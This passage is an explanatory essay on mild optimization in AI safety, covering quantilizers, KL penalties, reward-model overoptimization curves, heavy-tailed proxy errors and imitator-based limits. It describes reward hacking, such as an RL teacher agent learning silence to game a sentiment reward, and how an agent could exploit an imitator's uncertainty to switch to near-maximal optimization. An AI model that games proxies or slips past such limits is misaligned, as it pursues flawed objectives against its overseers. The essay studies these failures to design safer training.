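If the person would cause a disaster with a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes it with a probability of at most 100 times that, or one in 10,000. It reaches this limit when every disastrous action is in the top 1%. The bound holds no matter how wrong the objective's scores for those actions are. A maximizer has no such bound, and may always take an action that a person would take once in a billion times.

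Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee scores better on the objective. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as likely as before, all the hidden harm might come from that action, and the guarantee would fail. Designers therefore do best by making the highest-scoring actions exactly 1/q times as likely as before and dropping the others.

MIRI points out that quantilizers may avoid Armstrong's problem. Building a maximizer is often a good way to reach a target, but it would be bizarre for most people, so a quantilizer is unlikely to do it. This depends on whose behavior the base distribution describes, since building a powerful optimizer would be much less bizarre for an AI engineer than for an accountant.

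### One act, or ten thousand

The guarantee limits only how much worse the quantilizer is than its base, so it is reassuring only if the base is safe enough. A one in 10,000 chance of disaster would be excellent if the disaster were a spoiled batch of paperclips. But if the disaster in the example would kill all eight billion people, the same chance means 800,000 expected deaths from a single decision.

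Small risks also add up. If the quantilizer makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 percent, compared with about 1 percent for a person making the same decisions.

A quantilizer can increase the probability of a disaster by more when the disaster requires several steps. Suppose it takes a sequence of three particular actions, and a person would take each with a probability of one in 1,000. The person completes the sequence with a probability of one in a billion. A quantilizer that chooses each action separately can make each one 100 times as likely, or one in 10. It then completes the sequence with a probability of up to one in 1,000, which is a million times the person's probability.

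Designers can avoid this by having the quantilizer choose a single whole plan, so that the factor of 100 applies only once. But a single choice from the top 1 percent of human plans may not achieve much more than a good human would. Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### A penalty for straying

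Developers of language models commonly use a softer limit. They start with a base policy, π₀, which is usually the model before its final training, and reward a new policy, π, for its proxy score minus a penalty for moving away from the base:

average proxy score − β × KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) × ln[π(x)/π₀(x)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, measured here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A higher β keeps the new policy closer to the base policy.

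*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows what the best policy under this penalty looks like. It multiplies the base probability of each output by an exponential function of its score:

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(U(x)/β).

Outputs that the base policy would never produce therefore remain impossible, and unlikely ones become likely only if their scores are high enough. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) analyzes language model training with the same kind of formula. In that analysis, training improves the results if the learned reward is stable and accurate, but can amplify the reward's errors if it isn't.

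A KL penalty gives a weaker guarantee than a quantilizer because it limits the average change in an output's log-probability, not the largest change. A quantilizer with q = 1% has a KL divergence of ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, from its base distribution, and it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most one in 10,000. Another policy with the same divergence could raise that probability to about 38 percent if it diverged from the base only to make the disaster more likely. Whether it does depends on how high the proxy scores the disaster.

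### The overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as a language model moves away from its base. Asking people to grade enough answers would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the "gold" model, stood in for human judgment. The team trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

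The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL distance from the base, the gold score followed

- d × (α − β × d) when the model wrote n answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest
- d × (α − β × ln d) when the team trained the model by reinforcement learning.

α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the first curve peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. It returns to its starting point at 16 nats, or the best of about 24 million.

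Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data made overoptimization milder. An explicit KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early and didn't improve the score at any given KL distance, though this result may depend on the training settings.

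"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns against comparing KL distances between methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model than choosing the best of n answers did for a similar amount of optimization. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior greatly while adding little KL distance, so a distance that was safe for one method may be unsafe for another.

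*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a model on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, and fitted the reinforcement learning curve to their results. It used GPT-4's judgments to stand in for true quality. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not remove the decline.

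Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a model should move from its base given the amount of data behind the proxy. If people supply M comparisons between answers and the model may move K nats, they find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. It implies that the allowance should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would justify about 4.6 more nats and increase the improvement by only about a quarter.

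This guidance is useful for ordinary performance but of little use for judging the risk of disaster. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, an answer that nobody has compared with another is expected to be of average quality. A developer who sets the allowance too high therefore wastes effort but doesn't risk a catastrophe. The standard examples of failed objectives, by contrast, involve untested outcomes that are far worse than average.

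### The Goldilocks theorem

Marklund and colleagues follow their theorems on the minimum information in a safe objective with a more hopeful one, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It uses the same kind of KL penalty, with optimization pressure λ playing the role of 1/β. The base is a random choice among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's values. The theorem assumes that these policies sometimes differ in true value, so there is something to gain by choosing between them. Then, for any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy with at most that much information about the designer's values does better on average than the base at some level of pressure.

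With the penalty, very low optimization pressure λ shifts the policy slightly toward actions with high proxy scores, and true value changes by roughly λ times the covariance of proxy and true value under the base policy. Optimizing any proxy that tends to rise with true value under that policy therefore increases true value at first. The theorem doesn't establish how large the increase is or at what pressure optimization starts to do harm.

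An invented example shows the difference between proving that a safe level of optimization exists and finding it. Half the time, a base policy chooses a dull plan that scores 0 on both the proxy and true value. Otherwise it chooses a good plan that scores 1 on both, except that one time in a million it causes a disaster with a proxy score of 10 and a true value of −1,000.

| Pressure, λ | Average proxy score | Average true value | Chance of disaster |
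|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 in a million |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 1 in 58,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 1 in 8,900 |
| 1 | 0.84 | −11 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 9.92 | −991 | 99% |

Optimization is both safe and useful at around λ = 0.3. But a developer who ran 50 trials at λ = 1 would more likely than not see no disaster and measure an average true value of about 0.73, which looks better than the true optimum. To find the right level, the developer would have to know how likely the disaster is under the base policy and how much the proxy overrates it, and could use that same knowledge to correct the proxy.

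The theorem also guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, not that a designer's proxy is suitable, and the improvement may be tiny. But it does show that an objective with little information about human values can be useful at some level of optimization pressure.

### Enormous scores at almost no cost

Kwa and colleagues prove that when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty can fail even if it keeps the policy extremely close to the base model. The policy can behave almost exactly like the base model but very occasionally produce an output with an extremely high proxy score.

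Suppose the base model produces an output scoring more than t with probability 1/t³. A policy that produces outputs scoring more than 1,000 one time in a hundred raises the average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.15 nats. A policy that produces outputs scoring more than a million one time in 100,000 also raises it by at least 10 points, with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. Making the high-scoring outputs rarer and more extreme can raise the average score by any amount while the divergence shrinks toward zero. If true value has a light tail, the policy's average true value then ends up no higher than the base model's.

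Kwa and colleagues point out that many policies score well under the penalty, and that the details of training determine which one emerges. They also prove that the reassuring result for selecting high scores when errors are light-tailed and independent still holds when a KL penalty is relaxed instead.

Kwa and colleagues sampled scores at random and also searched for texts that one open reward model would overrate. The best text they found was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the original model and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Light tails also do not explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors in those proxies were not independent of true value, so the penalty's success with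 current models must partly depend on something other than light tails.

Designers can remove heavy tails by capping the proxy's score, but the cap can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program whose reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss. The program then receives the same penalty for a loss at that limit as for one ten times as large.

### An imitator that can't rule things out

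Nobody has a complete description of how a trusted person would act, so designers have to use a model that imitates the person as the base. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this substitution can remove most of the protection. Suppose a trusted person would never press a certain button, but the imitator presses it with probability 1 in 1,000. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what the person never does.

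Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the person's behavior and gives more weight to shorter programs. For every program that fits the record, another behaves identically until some new event occurs and then maximizes the objective as far as it can. The second program is longer because it has to describe the event, the objective and the search. If that takes 30 extra bits, the imitator must give it about a billionth of the first program's weight, and past behavior can't change that ratio because both programs fit it equally well. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to near-maximal optimization for a one-time penalty of about 30 bits, or 21 nats, however long the optimization continues.

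More data on the trusted person barely helps, because events that are simple to describe but have never happened before keep occurring. Other measures of distance can be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, which adds up the changes in probability, only actions that maximize the faulty objective become more likely.

One experiment limited how far an agent could move from its base model, the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and was rewarded for positive feeling in the student's replies. Over the whole conversation, its behavior could diverge from the base model's by up to 20 nats. The agent learned to say nothing, after which the student also said nothing, and each empty reply earned a middling reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, when the agent switched to silence, and staying silent added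 almost none.

With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less reliably. A second language model chose the original model's teaching over the 10-nat agent's about 85 percent of the time, and over the 20-nat agent's about 89 percent of the time. In longer conversations, where the allowance per word was smaller, silence was at least as common. Designers who limit the change per word may therefore allow a much larger change overall than they realize.

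A silent teacher is far from a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that an ideal imitator of this kind is unrealistic, and that their experiment leaves part of the theory untested, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. But an agent did exploit behavior that the imitator couldn't rule out, and the theorem depends most on that step.

One proposal is a more pessimistic imitator, which considers several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. If three models put an action at 10 percent, 2 percent and zero, it gets zero, and an agent with any finite KL allowance will never take it. When disagreement among the models makes the probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, staying close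 to this imitator guarantees staying at least as close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to build it efficiently, and the agent would sometimes have to wait for a human answer.

### What mildness costs

All these limits reduce what a machine can achieve. Suppose a person would come up with a working cure for cancer once in a trillion attempts. A quantilizer needs q of about one in a trillion to find it reliably. If the same person would cause a disaster once in a million attempts, the upper bound on the quantilizer's chance of disaster is a million, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed one. The real risk might still be small, since the bound describes the worst case. Cohen and colleagues expect their own method to allow "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and say they have no route to the best possible performance. Marklund and colleagues likewise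 accept that limiting a machine's abilities limits its value.

Milder optimization would be enough for many tasks. People don't need the best possible plan for running a power grid, and a machine that worked like an excellent engineer but much faster would be very valuable. The loss in performance is most serious for tasks that nobody knows how to do.

Competition makes the loss harder to accept. A company whose trading program draws from the top 1 percent of human strategies will probably lose money to a rival whose program uses the top 0.01 percent. Changing q takes one line of code, and the gains appear at once, while the extra risk may not show for years. As in the overoptimization curves, too much pressure eventually makes a product visibly worse, which gives developers a commercial reason to stop. But they will stop where ordinary performance peaks. In the example with the table, a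 company that had never seen the disaster would go well past the safe level. Keeping optimization mild would therefore require rules that bind competitors too, or owners willing to accept lower returns.

Designers also have to specify what counts as mild. A quantilizer needs a base distribution and a value of q, a penalty needs a base policy and a strength, and an aspiration-based agent needs safety criteria. Designers can get any of these wrong, but errors in a quantilizer's base distribution are less dangerous than errors in a maximizer's objective. If designers think the base has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster and the real chance is one in 100,000, the upper bound on the quantilizer's chance of causing it at q = 1% rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. A similar mistake in a maximizer's objective can make the disaster certain. The base also only has to make catastrophes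 rare, rather than rank all possible futures. Ordinary human behavior mostly keeps catastrophes rare in familiar situations.

In unfamiliar situations, the designers depend on an imitator's guess about what people would do, and Cohen and colleagues have shown how an agent could exploit that guess. The case for mild optimization is therefore strongest for limited tasks that resemble what people already do and involve too few decisions for small risks to add up. A hand-written objective could be safe for such tasks even if maximizing it would be disastrous, although much of the safety would come from the human behavior in the base distribution rather than from the objective. Bostrom made a similar exception for machines confined to small tasks.
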